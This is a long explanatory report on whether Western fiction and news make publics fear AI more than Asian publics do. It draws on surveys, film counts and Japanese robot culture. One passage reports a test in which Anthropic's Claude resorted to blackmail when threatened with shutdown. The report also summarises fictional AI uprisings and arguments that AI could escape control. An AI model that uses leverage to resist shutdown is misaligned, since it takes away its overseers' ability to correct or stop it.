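# Do Western Stories Make People Fear AI? Fiction, News and Public Attitudes Across Cultures

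## The claim that Western stories make people fear AI

In international surveys, people in the United States, Britain and other rich Western countries tend to report more worry about artificial intelligence (AI) than people in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America. One popular hypothesis, which this report calls the story explanation, is that Western publics fear AI more because their fiction and news portray it as a threat. Western audiences have spent decades watching fiction in which machines turn on their makers, and in recent years they have also read news reports in which scientists and company founders warn of human extinction.

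The claim predates ChatGPT. In 2018 Taro Aso, then Japan's deputy prime minister, contrasted a "Western way of thinking", in which robots steal jobs, with a Japanese one, in which they lighten the ordinary worker's load. Chandran's *Japan, unlike the West, is not scared of robots stealing jobs* reports that Aso pointed to "Astro Boy" and "Doraemon", comics in which robots always help people. Hiroki Habuka, a specialist in AI policy, gives a similar account in *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, an interview with CSIS, a Washington think tank. He says that Japan has a "robot-friendly culture" and that its animation and manga have long presented robots as friends.

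More recent versions of the claim come from the American technology industry and the White House, and they put much of the blame on "doomers", a dismissive word for people who expect AI to end in disaster. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power most of the industry. In January 2026 TechSpot reported his complaint that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative", though he allowed that it was too simplistic to dismiss either side entirely. By the summer his tone had hardened. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he wants Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence policy and calls talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense".

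David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, blamed public distrust of AI on donors' money more than on films. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a post in which he attributed it to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He drew on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, who traces more than $1 billion for work on extinction risk to a small circle of donors. Most of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and counts rogue AI among the gravest dangers. As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI, against 39% of Americans. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he extended the contrast to "Western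 countries" in general.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, blames AI companies and journalists instead. In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Ng (2025) accuses leading AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful, for instance by comparing them to nuclear weapons. He says journalists then made things worse, and gives the example of a report on the American news programme *60 Minutes* about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. Skilled researchers had worked hard to corner the model, but Ng complains that many people came away thinking the behaviour had arisen naturally.

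Huang, Sacks and Ng would all welcome a calmer public. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that Huang sells more chips when AI grows and governments restrict it less, though it also quotes a business professor, Erik Gordon, who thinks Huang is a genuine optimist. But people on the other side of the argument complain about the same films, which is some reason not to dismiss the claim as lobbying. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, recalls that when the institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it".

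There are reasons to doubt that effective altruists and their donors made Americans fear AI. Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors by Weiss-Blatt's account, told Roytburg that it supports nonpartisan work on real risks and sees enormous potential in AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised a stronger objection, that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. Sacks's polling figures show only that Americans and Chinese answer a question differently, and the two countries differ in many ways besides their exposure to effective altruists.

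### Five premises

None of these speakers sets out the argument step by step. It needs something like the following:

1. Western fiction is darker about AI than other fiction.
2. English-language news stresses catastrophe more than other news.
3. Western publics are more fearful of AI.
4. Exposure to dark stories about AI raises fear.
5. The effect is large enough, and other causes are weak enough, to explain the gap between countries.

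Either darker fiction or darker news would give the explanation its starting point, so only one of the two premises about content has to be true, along with all three of the other premises.

The premise about fiction would be weaker if a fair sample of Japanese, Chinese or Indian fiction had as many murderous machines as a Western sample, or if the Western sample turned out to be mostly hopeful. What people watch also matters more than what their own country's studios produce. If audiences in Delhi and Osaka know the Terminator as well as audiences in Ohio do, a contrast between national film industries cannot explain much. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–23. They found that stories about armed AI from English-language popular culture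 were familiar in all four countries, with some variation, and that India and Japan had distinct stories as well. The survey was exploratory and its designers did not aim to generalise from it, so it is only a reason for caution about comparing national film industries.

For news, the premise fails if extinction takes up only a small share of English-language AI coverage, or if it takes up as large a share in Chinese, German or Portuguese papers. A single misleading broadcast, however many people saw it, cannot establish those proportions.

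Whether Western publics are more fearful of AI depends heavily on the question asked. Sacks's figures measure whether people think AI does more good than harm. A person can expect more harm than good because of fake videos and unemployment, without thinking about machines taking over. Awareness of an argument, agreement with it and worry about it are also separate things. The premise that Western publics are more fearful would be weakened if the gap shrank or reversed when pollsters asked directly about worry, or if Western countries differed among themselves as much as they differ from the rest. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that China's apparent optimism may be hard to tell from fear, because so many people there remember losing their jobs, or seeing others lose theirs, in the 1990s.

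Experiments are needed to test whether dark stories raise fear. If people who watch a killer-robot film come out no more afraid than people who watch something else, or if the added fear is gone within days, the premise is weak. A correlation between viewing and fear would not be enough to support it, since anxious people may seek out frightening stories. The same stories can also affect people in opposite ways. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology quoted in the NZ Herald, thinks that films about malicious machines "fuel a great deal of alarm" among most of the public, and also that science fiction feeds the optimism of Silicon Valley, where many people grew up on it. Bode and colleagues noted that scholars had done far more to catalogue such stories than to study how audiences receive them.

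Some evidence already casts some doubt on the idea that news and campaigning make people fear AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Existential risk, meaning the danger of human extinction or something comparably final, was the weakest theme in every demographic group; jobs and children were the strongest. In 2025 Ng thought that a significant part of the public had come to believe AI could end the world, but in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) Ng cites a large study by a British group and concludes that the extinction message "has largely failed". Still, tests of this kind measure what mobilises people, and a message can frighten someone without moving them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* itself lists the avoidance of thoughts about death among the reasons why talk of extinction is ineffective.

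The last premise depends partly on arithmetic. Stories' contribution to the gap between two countries is roughly the difference in exposure multiplied by the effect of exposure on a person. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60% of Americans and 30% of Chinese people see or read many dark AI stories, and that this makes a person 10 percentage points less likely to see more benefit than harm in AI. Stories would then account for 0.3 × 10 = 3 points of Sacks's 44-point gap. With the same difference in exposure, the effect would have to be about 147 points to account for the whole gap, which is impossible. Even if every American saw or read many such stories and no Chinese person did, the effect would have to be 44 points. So stories could differ between countries and frighten people but still explain very little of the gap.

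Other causes could explain whatever remains of the gap in attitudes between countries. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, starts from the different economic outlooks and job prospects of young people in the two countries. According to a column in The Manila Times (2026), people are more positive about AI where they trust governments, employers and technology companies to use and regulate it responsibly. If the gap mostly closed once researchers compared people with similar prospects and similar trust, there would be little left for stories to explain.

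### Narratives, imaginaries, frames and arguments

Scholars use several terms that are narrower than "story". An AI narrative is a recurring story about intelligent machines, in fiction, news or policy. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, applies the term to stories about robots, androids and automata, and to science reporting as well as novels and films. An imaginary, short for "sociotechnical imaginary", is a vision of the future that a society or institution shares and acts on. A frame is the angle from which a news report presents its subject, such as risk, progress or national competition.

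Narendra Modi's speech at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 (PMINDIA, 2026) can illustrate the difference between a narrative, an imaginary and a frame. When Modi told the audience to give AI "the open sky" but keep command of it, he was using the narrative that a powerful machine serves people well as long as they stay in charge. The imaginary is the larger picture of an India that "does not see fear in AI" and "sees fortune in AI", together with what the state does about it, from building chips and data centres to retraining workers. The speech is not enough to establish whether ordinary Indians share that picture. The frame is added by whoever reports the speech. One newspaper could present it as progress and lead with the three Indian companies that launched models at the summit. Another could present it as a race against the United States and China, and a third could pick out Modi's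 remarks on deepfakes and children's safety and write about risk.

A catastrophic-risk argument, by contrast, gives reasons for thinking that advanced AI could escape control, or that people could misuse it so badly that it kills very many of them or ends humanity. It doesn't depend on a plot or a villain. Javorsky's institute takes the danger seriously, but Javorsky insists that actual AI systems "have no malevolence". A person can therefore know the killer robot from many films without ever having heard the argument, or accept the argument and find the films silly.

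### Four hopes and four fears

The standard catalogue of AI narratives is *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Cave and Dihal of the University of Cambridge. It surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives people much longer and healthier lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity or their humanity along the way |
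| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs human labour, and people lose their sense of purpose |
| Gratification: AI fulfils desires, including those for friendship and romance | Alienation: people stop needing one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI escapes human control and turns on humanity |

Control links the two halves of each pair. An army of intelligent weapons is reassuring as long as it obeys, but becomes the threat in stories about an uprising.

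The catalogue alone cannot support the claim that Western stories make people fear AI. As Bode and colleagues observe, its 300 works are mostly Western and in English, so there is nothing to compare them with. The Global AI Narratives project later looked at other regions, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The catalogue's even split between hopes and fears also does not show how often people tell each story. The Royal Society's account, also limited to the English-speaking West, cites the prevalence of fearful narratives as one reason for studying the subject.

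The catalogue can be used to check whether people's fears resemble the stories. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports the AI fears of 330 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Lost jobs came up 144 times, irresponsible use by countries or businesses 66 times, misinformation 55 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times. Some people therefore share the fear in the uprising narrative, but they are a minority. Misinformation has no obvious place among the eight narratives, which suggests that people got that fear elsewhere, perhaps from what they see online.

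Fear of unemployment is the difficult case. Obsolescence is one of the eight, so a defender of the story explanation could attribute this fear to stories too. But many people worry about losing their jobs for reasons unrelated to fiction, and a hypothesis that attributes every fear with some counterpart in fiction to stories is very hard to refute. The version about killer robots and extinction is narrower and easier to test.

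### Which West?

People who make the claim rarely say what they mean by "the West", and there are at least three possibilities.

The polling company Gallup wrote of a "Paradox of the Worried West", but "West" here may simply mean rich countries. Gault (2026) explains in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future. If wealth is what matters, people in Japan and South Korea should be about as worried as Americans, despite their comics about friendly robots. That would count against the story explanation, because it would point to something that rich economies have in common.

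"The West" may also mean Europe and the countries that Europeans settled. Ng seems to use this meaning in the phrase "large parts of Europe and the western world". Under this definition, Germany, Sweden and Poland should resemble the United States in their attitudes to AI, and Japan and South Korea should not. The literary history fits fairly well, since the word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots destroy their masters. Sweden fits less well, because the Manila Times column lists it with South Korea, India and Nigeria among the countries far more excited about AI than the United States.

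"Western" may also mean the Anglosphere, the rich, mainly English-speaking countries, here the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. This reading fits the story explanation best, because people usually blame Hollywood and English-language news. It also leads to the most specific predictions. Worry should be lower where English is not the main language, so Britons should be more afraid than the French, and English-speaking Canadians more afraid than Quebecers. Indians and Nigerians who follow the news in English should worry more than neighbours who do not.

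Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reports that fear of losing control over AI is seen in China as a purely American problem. On that view, even "the Anglosphere" may be too broad a label for where the fear is found. Sacks spoke of "Western countries" at Davos, but the figures Sacks gave were for the United States and China, and they are consistent with a pattern that is Western, Anglosphere or only American.

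## Hope and fear in English-language fiction about intelligent machines

The story of an artificial servant that turns on its maker is older than computers and Hollywood. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) traces the fear of uncontrollable machines to the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay figure that sometimes escapes its master's control. Later writers and film-makers kept this plot but changed who was to blame and how many people were in danger.

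### From Frankenstein to The Matrix

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist makes a creature from corpses and abandons it, and it kills his family and friends in revenge. Much of the blame falls on the scientist. But the creature is alone and isn't a machine, so it hardly endangers anyone beyond the people close to him.

Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* replaced the single creature with a workforce of biological robots that people mass-produce to do all their work. The robots rebel together, and humanity dies out. In Fritz Lang's German film *Metropolis* (1927), the robot has a metal body. An inventor gives it the face of Maria, a woman the city's workers trust, and sends it to incite them to riot. This robot is following orders, so the danger comes from the man who controls it and from the workers' inability to tell it from a person.

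HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), showed that a trusted machine could become lethal without hating anyone. HAL has a calm voice and no body, and kills most of the crew. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* (2024), an article based on a book about AI in the cinema, calls HAL's motives ambiguous. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name attributes the killings to contradictory orders.

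In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government hands its nuclear weapons to a supercomputer to make war less likely. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes command of the world, offering peace in exchange for obedience. Because Colossus is still pursuing the purpose its designers gave it, the film is the closest of these stories to the modern worry that an AI could do harm by carrying out its instructions too thoroughly.

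*The Terminator* (1984) combined the military computer with the robot in human form. Skynet, a defence network, becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity and sends a killer robot, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back in time to stop the resistance. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have won before the film begins. They draw energy from human bodies and keep people's minds in a simulated world, so most people do not know there was a war.

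Two of the most influential works in this tradition, *R.U.R.* and *Metropolis*, come from outside the English-speaking world. The *List of artificial intelligence films* opens with *Metropolis*, another German film and a Soviet one. Its first American entry, *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, dates from 1951. The uprising narrative is therefore Western in the broad sense that includes central Europe. Because much of the plot came from elsewhere, any argument that blames the Anglosphere in particular has to rest on the number and reach of its later films.

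### Obedient and friendly machines

English-language writers objected to the uprising narrative long before *The Terminator*. Isaac Asimov disliked the habit of treating every artificial being as a monster, which people now call the "Frankenstein complex", and gave his fictional robots three laws. A robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other laws. As Osawa and colleagues point out, the laws are a narrative device, and most of the stories in *I, Robot* (1950) are about behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the laws alone. The robots cause a lot of trouble in these stories, usually because they are trying to obey.

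The android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–94) is a loyal officer who wants to become more human. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a reprogrammed machine that protects a boy from a more advanced killer, and the boy teaches it not to kill. Curtin suggests in *Apocalypse Delayed* that, despite such characters, most viewers remembered the apocalypse and the dangerous machines. This is plausible, since articles about AI still often use pictures of the Terminator, but Curtin has no audience figures to support it.

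American hopes for intelligent machines also have a history outside the cinema. In *The Steam Man of the Prairies*, a cheap adventure novel of 1868, a steam-powered man pulls a carriage. According to Jacobin's *Back to the Future* (2024), 19th-century American workers dreaded machines that would outcompete them, while capitalists anticipated such machines with glee. Liu and Li argue in *自动机、机器人、赛博格* ("Automaton, Robot, Cyborg") that the American robot at first expressed early 20th-century worries about alienation from technology, and that consumerism then moved its image away from that of an alienated worker.

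In *Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on the founders of the field, Kelly finds that American popular culture was "awash in visions of technologically advanced futures" by the early 1950s. Three of those founders, Herbert Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, made very large claims about what technology would do for society. In Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2023), the chapter on how America imagines intelligent machines is titled "Fiery the angels fell". The line comes from *Blade Runner* (1982), in which a fugitive android misquotes William Blake's poem *America*, where the angels rose rather than fell.

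### Counting films instead of choosing them

A history made up of famous examples cannot show how dark the tradition is as a whole. In *Why Do We Fear The Robopocalypse?*, Korać (2024) looks for the sources of robot fear in nine films, including *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and the first reason he gives for choosing them is that they tell dystopian stories. This selection suits a study of dystopian films, but it cannot show that films about AI are usually dystopian. Even one of these nine, *The Invisible Boy* (1957), has a friendly machine, a robot that befriends a child and later shuts down the evil supercomputer.

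A sample of famous films can overrepresent dark ones even when nobody is looking for dark films. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 out of 100 AI films are dark, and that one in three dark films becomes famous but only one in ten of the others does. That gives 10 famous dark films and 7 other famous ones. A critic who knows only the famous films will conclude that most AI films are dark, though 70 of the 100 are not.

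The idea that stories make people fear AI gives some reason to consider how famous a film is, because films can hardly frighten people who have never seen or heard of them. The ideal count would include every film and weight each by the size of its audience, but in practice researchers and enthusiasts have counted titles.

The most useful count is *Untold AI* (2018), a series of posts by the designer Christopher Noessel on the blog Sci-fi Interfaces. He started with a workshop's list and added titles from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, for a total of 120 films and series. He scored each one from −2 (very negative about AI) to +2 (very positive). *The Terminator* got −2. *Transformers* got 0 because its good and bad machines balance out, and *Star Trek: The Next Generation* got +2 for Data, even though Data has an evil brother.

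Sci-fi Interfaces shows the average starting very low with *Metropolis*, rising sharply with the helpful robots of the 1950s and ending slightly below zero in 2017. Noessel also checked whether the average would differ for viewers who knew only the previous 35 years of films, and by 2017 it was almost the same.

One person assigned all the scores, and the sample is skewed in more than one direction. Every film in a series counts separately, so there are five *Terminator* films and three *Matrix* films, but also six from *Star Wars* and five from *Transformers*. Noessel left out useful, low-risk technology, such as the automatic doors in *Star Trek*, as well as the ship's computer from the original series. These exclusions probably make the total look darker, because unobtrusive, useful machines are the easiest to leave out.

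The Conversation gives a gloomier account of more than 50 films about human-level AI, describing fear of AI as "remarkably consistent" across seven decades. But recent filmmakers question that fear more and include sympathetic machines such as the rubbish-collecting robot in *WALL-E*. The two accounts are compatible because some frightening machines can appear in every decade while the average film stays close to neutral.

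Osawa and colleagues used a different unit, the individual machine. With critics and a writer from Japan's association of science-fiction writers, they selected 115 fictional AIs, 52 of them from works first published in the United States and 55 from Japanese works, and rated each on several traits, including friendliness to humans. They then sorted the machines into four groups:

| Group | Number | Average friendliness (0 to 1) | An example |
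|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike characters | 46 | 0.84 | The robots of *I, Robot* |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet |
| Simple machines | 18 | 0.58 | The mother robot in "The Mechanical Mice" |
| Buddies, such as vehicles | 26 | 0.56 | HAL 9000 |

The average, weighted by group size, is about 0.73, well towards the friendly end. Skynet belongs to one of the friendliest groups, which shows how unrepresentative a famous villain can be. But the experts chose the works for variety, influence and originality, so the works are not a random sample, and the average combines American and Japanese fiction.

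Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, examined almost 100 recent works of science fiction and interviewed technologists, writers and other experts. They wanted to close the gap between the killer robot of popular culture and the likely near-term effects of AI on policy and society. Their study is therefore useful for finding other subjects writers could explore, but it does not measure how often they choose a killer robot.

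Science fiction has also become darker in ways that have little to do with AI. The Pudding's *Who killed the world?* (2024) used a language model, with manual checks on samples, to code the plots of the 200 science-fiction films and series with the most IMDb votes from each decade since the 1950s. Threats to humanity's existence were as common in the early decades as in recent ones, but recent stories are much more likely to be set in a dystopia or a ruined world, with inequality and other social forces among the things the heroes must overcome. Some viewers' pessimism about the future may therefore come from films that have no intelligent machines in them.

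By these counts, English-language fiction about AI is mixed and perhaps slightly negative, but much milder than the usual list of classics suggests. The counts cannot show that it is darker than other fiction. Sci-fi Interfaces found that American companies produced or co-produced 103 of the 120 titles, while India, which makes far more films than the United States, accounted for four. Noessel warns that the databases probably favour works in English.

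### What the British public had heard in 2019

A survey from before ChatGPT gives some idea of which of these stories had reached the public. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports the answers of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, weighted to represent the population. The 85% who had heard of AI saw one sentence for each of the eight hopes and fears in Cave and Dihal's catalogue. They said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, and rated their feelings about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1–3 as concern and 8–10 as excitement.

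| Narrative | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% |

Uprising was the third best known, behind a fear and a hope about everyday life and work. The sentence describing it was mild, with no mention of rebellion or killing: "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." The 44% may therefore include people who were thinking of something much less dramatic than Skynet. Asked how likely it was to come true, 30% gave it a high score and 16% a low one.

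Familiarity and concern were not closely related. Only a fifth of people had heard that we might come to prefer AI's company to one another's, yet this worried as many people as the widely known idea that machines would replace us. The comparison is imperfect because the sentence describing replacement also mentioned relationships and socialising, an overlap that Cave and colleagues attribute to an oversight. Still, people seem able to worry about an idea the first time they hear it. Two of the supposed hopes, stronger military power and an AI that makes the perfect friend, also caused more concern than excitement.

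Few respondents mentioned fiction unprompted. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 14 did. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose robot boy wants his mother to love him, and two named *The Terminator*. But a quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots, which Cave and colleagues attribute partly to films giving AI a body. People can absorb an image from a film without naming it, so the number who mentioned fiction doesn't measure its influence. The researchers also didn't report whether respondents who knew the uprising narrative were more worried than those who didn't. That comparison would have been a more direct test, though it could only have shown a correlation.

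### Drama needs something to go wrong

Dark plots may reflect the needs of storytelling more than a culture's beliefs. The Pudding quotes Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park* and directed the robot thriller *Westworld*: "If you imagine a future that's wonderful, you don't have a story." Machines are also convenient villains because, as Noessel observes, making a robot evil does not condemn any country or ideology. A benevolent superintelligence is a poor subject because everything simply works. On this view, a society could be hopeful about AI and still make films about murderous computers.

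Some of these plots may be about oppression rather than technology. According to a review of the essay collection *AI Narratives* in Reviews in History, Dihal's chapter connects the uprising narrative with narratives of slavery and argues that an AI might be justified in resisting enslavement. *R.U.R.* fits that reading well, since its robots are workers whom people buy and sell. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) also treats fictional AI as a way of writing about racism and colonialism. It is not clear that audiences who side with the robots learn to fear AI from these stories.

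A story can have conflict without making the machine its cause. The futurist Brian David Johnson, in Scientific American, complains that the sentient creation typically "rises up and kills you", and offers *Robot & Frank* (2012) as an exception. Its hero, a retired burglar, recruits his care robot for new burglaries. Scientific American also describes a scriptwriting contest whose winning entry is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, and the trouble begins with a murder. Making the machine the villain is therefore a choice, even if writers make it only because of what they expect audiences to believe or pay for.

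Stories also need conflict about as much in Tokyo or Mumbai as in Los Angeles. That need could explain why fiction everywhere contains dangerous machines but not, by itself, why one country's fiction might contain more of them than another's. If a fair comparison found such a difference, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps history, religion or the film business.

A film can frighten its audience whether the screenwriter feared AI or merely needed a villain. The argument that writers make machines dangerous for the sake of drama is therefore a reason not to infer a culture's beliefs from its films. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that films make people afraid, which needs to be tested with experiments. The objection would be stronger if viewers made allowances for the genre and treated a killer computer as no more of a forecast than a haunted house.

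## Robots and AI in Japanese, Chinese and Korean culture

People who blame Western stories for the fear of AI usually contrast the West with Japan. Taro Aso and Hiroki Habuka described Japan as a country that sees robots as friends, and popular writers now say much the same about Korea. Cann's *What America Could Learn From Asia's Robot Revolution* presents humanoid machines in both countries as partners that help care for old people and lead religious rituals. Japan is a useful test because it is about as rich as the West, so wealth could not explain a large difference in fear.

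### Astro Boy, Shinto and the factory

Three things usually support the claim that the Japanese have a special affinity with robots: popular fiction, religion and the country's experience of automation.

Japan's most famous fictional robot is Astro Boy, whom Osamu Tezuka began drawing in the early 1950s. A scientist builds him to replace a dead son and then rejects him, as the scientist in *Frankenstein* rejects his creature. But a kinder professor takes the robot in, and he becomes a hero who fights crime. Doraemon, who first appeared in 1969, is a robot cat from the future who lends gadgets to a hapless schoolboy. The gadgets often cause trouble, usually because the boy misuses them.

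MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania*, add several giant robots to the list and conclude that popular Japanese fiction has generally portrayed robots positively. The giants are weaker evidence than Astro Boy because a boy steers Ironman by remote control and a pilot sits inside Gundam, which makes these machines closer to vehicles than to friends. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people’s culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, describe the difference from Western fiction more cautiously, noting that Japanese stories also have evil robots but seldom set all the humans against all the robots.

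The religious argument starts from Shinto, in which spirits can inhabit natural things. If a stone or a tree can have a spirit, perhaps a robot can too. Buddhism denies that anyone has a permanent soul, so lacking one does not set a robot apart from humans. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that robots could realise their Buddha-nature. Judaism, Christianity and Islam, by contrast, forbid idols and usurping God's role, and in Genesis God makes humans in his own image. A believer might therefore see a humanlike machine as an offence. Makoto Nishimura, who built an early Japanese robot, saw no such problem. In 1928 he reasoned that if humans are nature's children, artificial humans are "nature's grandchildren".

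By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States. As MacDorman and colleagues explain, large Japanese companies promised long-term employment and retrained workers when they automated, while American companies more often dismissed them. The government later promoted robots as an answer to an ageing population and a shortage of carers, and Sony and Honda put friendly machines such as the robot dog Aibo on public display. People who have seen robots arrive without layoffs have a good practical reason to be relaxed about them, with or without the influence of Astro Boy or Shinto. This employment history therefore competes with the story explanation as much as it supports it.

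### How officials and engineers use culture

Looking back on interviews with Japanese robotics researchers, MacDorman and colleagues noticed that many cited Shinto animism to explain why Japan accepts robots, but none admitted to believing in it. Their views on whether a robot could be conscious were closer to those of American philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. Several said that robot heroes in manga had drawn them to the field as children, though some of their colleagues doubted that explanation too. The interviews suggest that animism has become a standard answer when foreigners ask why Japan accepts robots. Religion may still matter, because people can inherit habits of thought from a religion they no longer believe in.

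The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who wrote *Robo sapiens japanicus* (2017), looks at who benefits from the friendly picture of robots. In an interview, Robertson and the anthropologist Daniel White discuss how engineers and government officials imagine people living intimately and harmoniously with robots. One of Robertson's examples is Innovation 25, a 2007 government plan that came with an illustrated story about the Inobes, an imaginary family of 2025. Grandparents, parents and children live under one roof, and a robot helps around the house. Robertson argues that such visions use new technology to defend an old-fashioned idea of the family and offer an alternative to admitting more foreign carers. Robertson also suggests that people who find robots eerie at first get over it fairly quickly. If so, some of Japan's ease with robots may come from exposure.

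In *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, White and Katsuno (2022) point out that engineers cannot build a machine that recognises or displays emotions without choosing one model of emotion over others, so they build some cultural differences into the product and leave others out. White and Katsuno also wrote a chapter in Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* on Japanese efforts to engineer robots "with heart". Its subtitle includes the phrase "politics of cultural difference". On this view, the people who fund and sell robots help create the contrast between a warm Japanese robot and a cold Western one.

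Šabanović (2014) reached a similar conclusion from interviews and watching Japanese roboticists at work. The developers of the therapeutic robot seal Paro and the humanoid HRP-2, for example, appealed to Japanese culture to justify their scientific approach and to make the public more likely to accept the results.

Funerals for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, show how hard it is to separate culture from marketing. The owners' grief may well be sincere, but it also helped Sony's business. They have held services for their broken robots at Kofukuji, a rural temple. Anthropology News reports that a former Sony executive spoke at one service and suggested that Aibo's popularity long after Sony stopped making it in 2006 was one reason Sony relaunched it in 2018.

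More recent research on policy supports the critics. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) introduces ten new studies. In one of them, Diletta Fabiani examines Japanese official documents and parliamentary debates from 2021 to 2024. Officials presented Japan as open to AI, and AI as a remedy for the country's shrinking population. They preferred light regulation, though they paid more attention to copyright and disinformation over time. Fabiani concludes that the government, rather than the population, is the main force promoting AI in Japan.

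Japanese affection for robots may still be real. Politicians invoke Astro Boy because people already know and like him. But a politician's account of the national character is poor evidence of what people feel, especially when the politician wants them to buy or accept robots.

### Machines out of control in Japanese fiction

Japan also has plenty of dark science fiction. The best-known example abroad is probably *Akira* (1988), in which military experiments on children with psychic powers lead to the destruction of Tokyo. The film is about weapons and reckless scientists and has no AI, so it is better evidence of distrust of the state than of fear of machines.

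*Ghost in the Shell* (1995) is more relevant. A program that a government agency created for espionage becomes self-aware, breaks into people's minds and asks for political asylum. It then persuades a cyborg police officer to merge with it. The program has escaped human control, but it wants to live and reproduce, and the film leaves open whether its success is a disaster.

Some Japanese works tell stories of AI uprisings. The animated series *Vivy: Fluorite Eye's Song* (2021) opens with AIs massacring people, and its heroine, an android singer, spends a century trying to prevent the massacre. *Pluto* (2023) turns an Astro Boy story into a murder mystery in which someone is destroying the world's most advanced robots. In another study that Schneider and Yu introduce, Victor Marquet-Saget compared these two series with *Ghost in the Shell*, *Gene of AI* and the 1980 *Astro Boy*. He found that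 Japanese animation often balances fear of artificial creatures with friendlier AI characters.

Five works are too few to show how common each kind of story is. But the balance that Marquet-Saget describes resembles that of English-language fiction, which has both Skynet and Data. Japanese audiences also know many of the English-language stories about armed AI. The two traditions probably do differ, since no American robot hero has quite the standing of Astro Boy, but the difference is smaller than the usual contrast suggests.

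### Do the Japanese like robots more?

Researchers began testing the claim about Japanese attitudes in the 2000s, and the first results surprised them. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) used a questionnaire to compare Dutch, Chinese and Japanese participants. The Japanese participants were significantly more concerned than the others about the effect of robots on society. One suggested explanation was that they had seen more of robots and so knew more about their shortcomings.

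The 2007 study extended the comparison to 467 people in seven countries, who rated 14 statements from 1 to 5. A higher average means a more negative attitude.

| Country | People | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Robots with emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
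| Netherlands | 41 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

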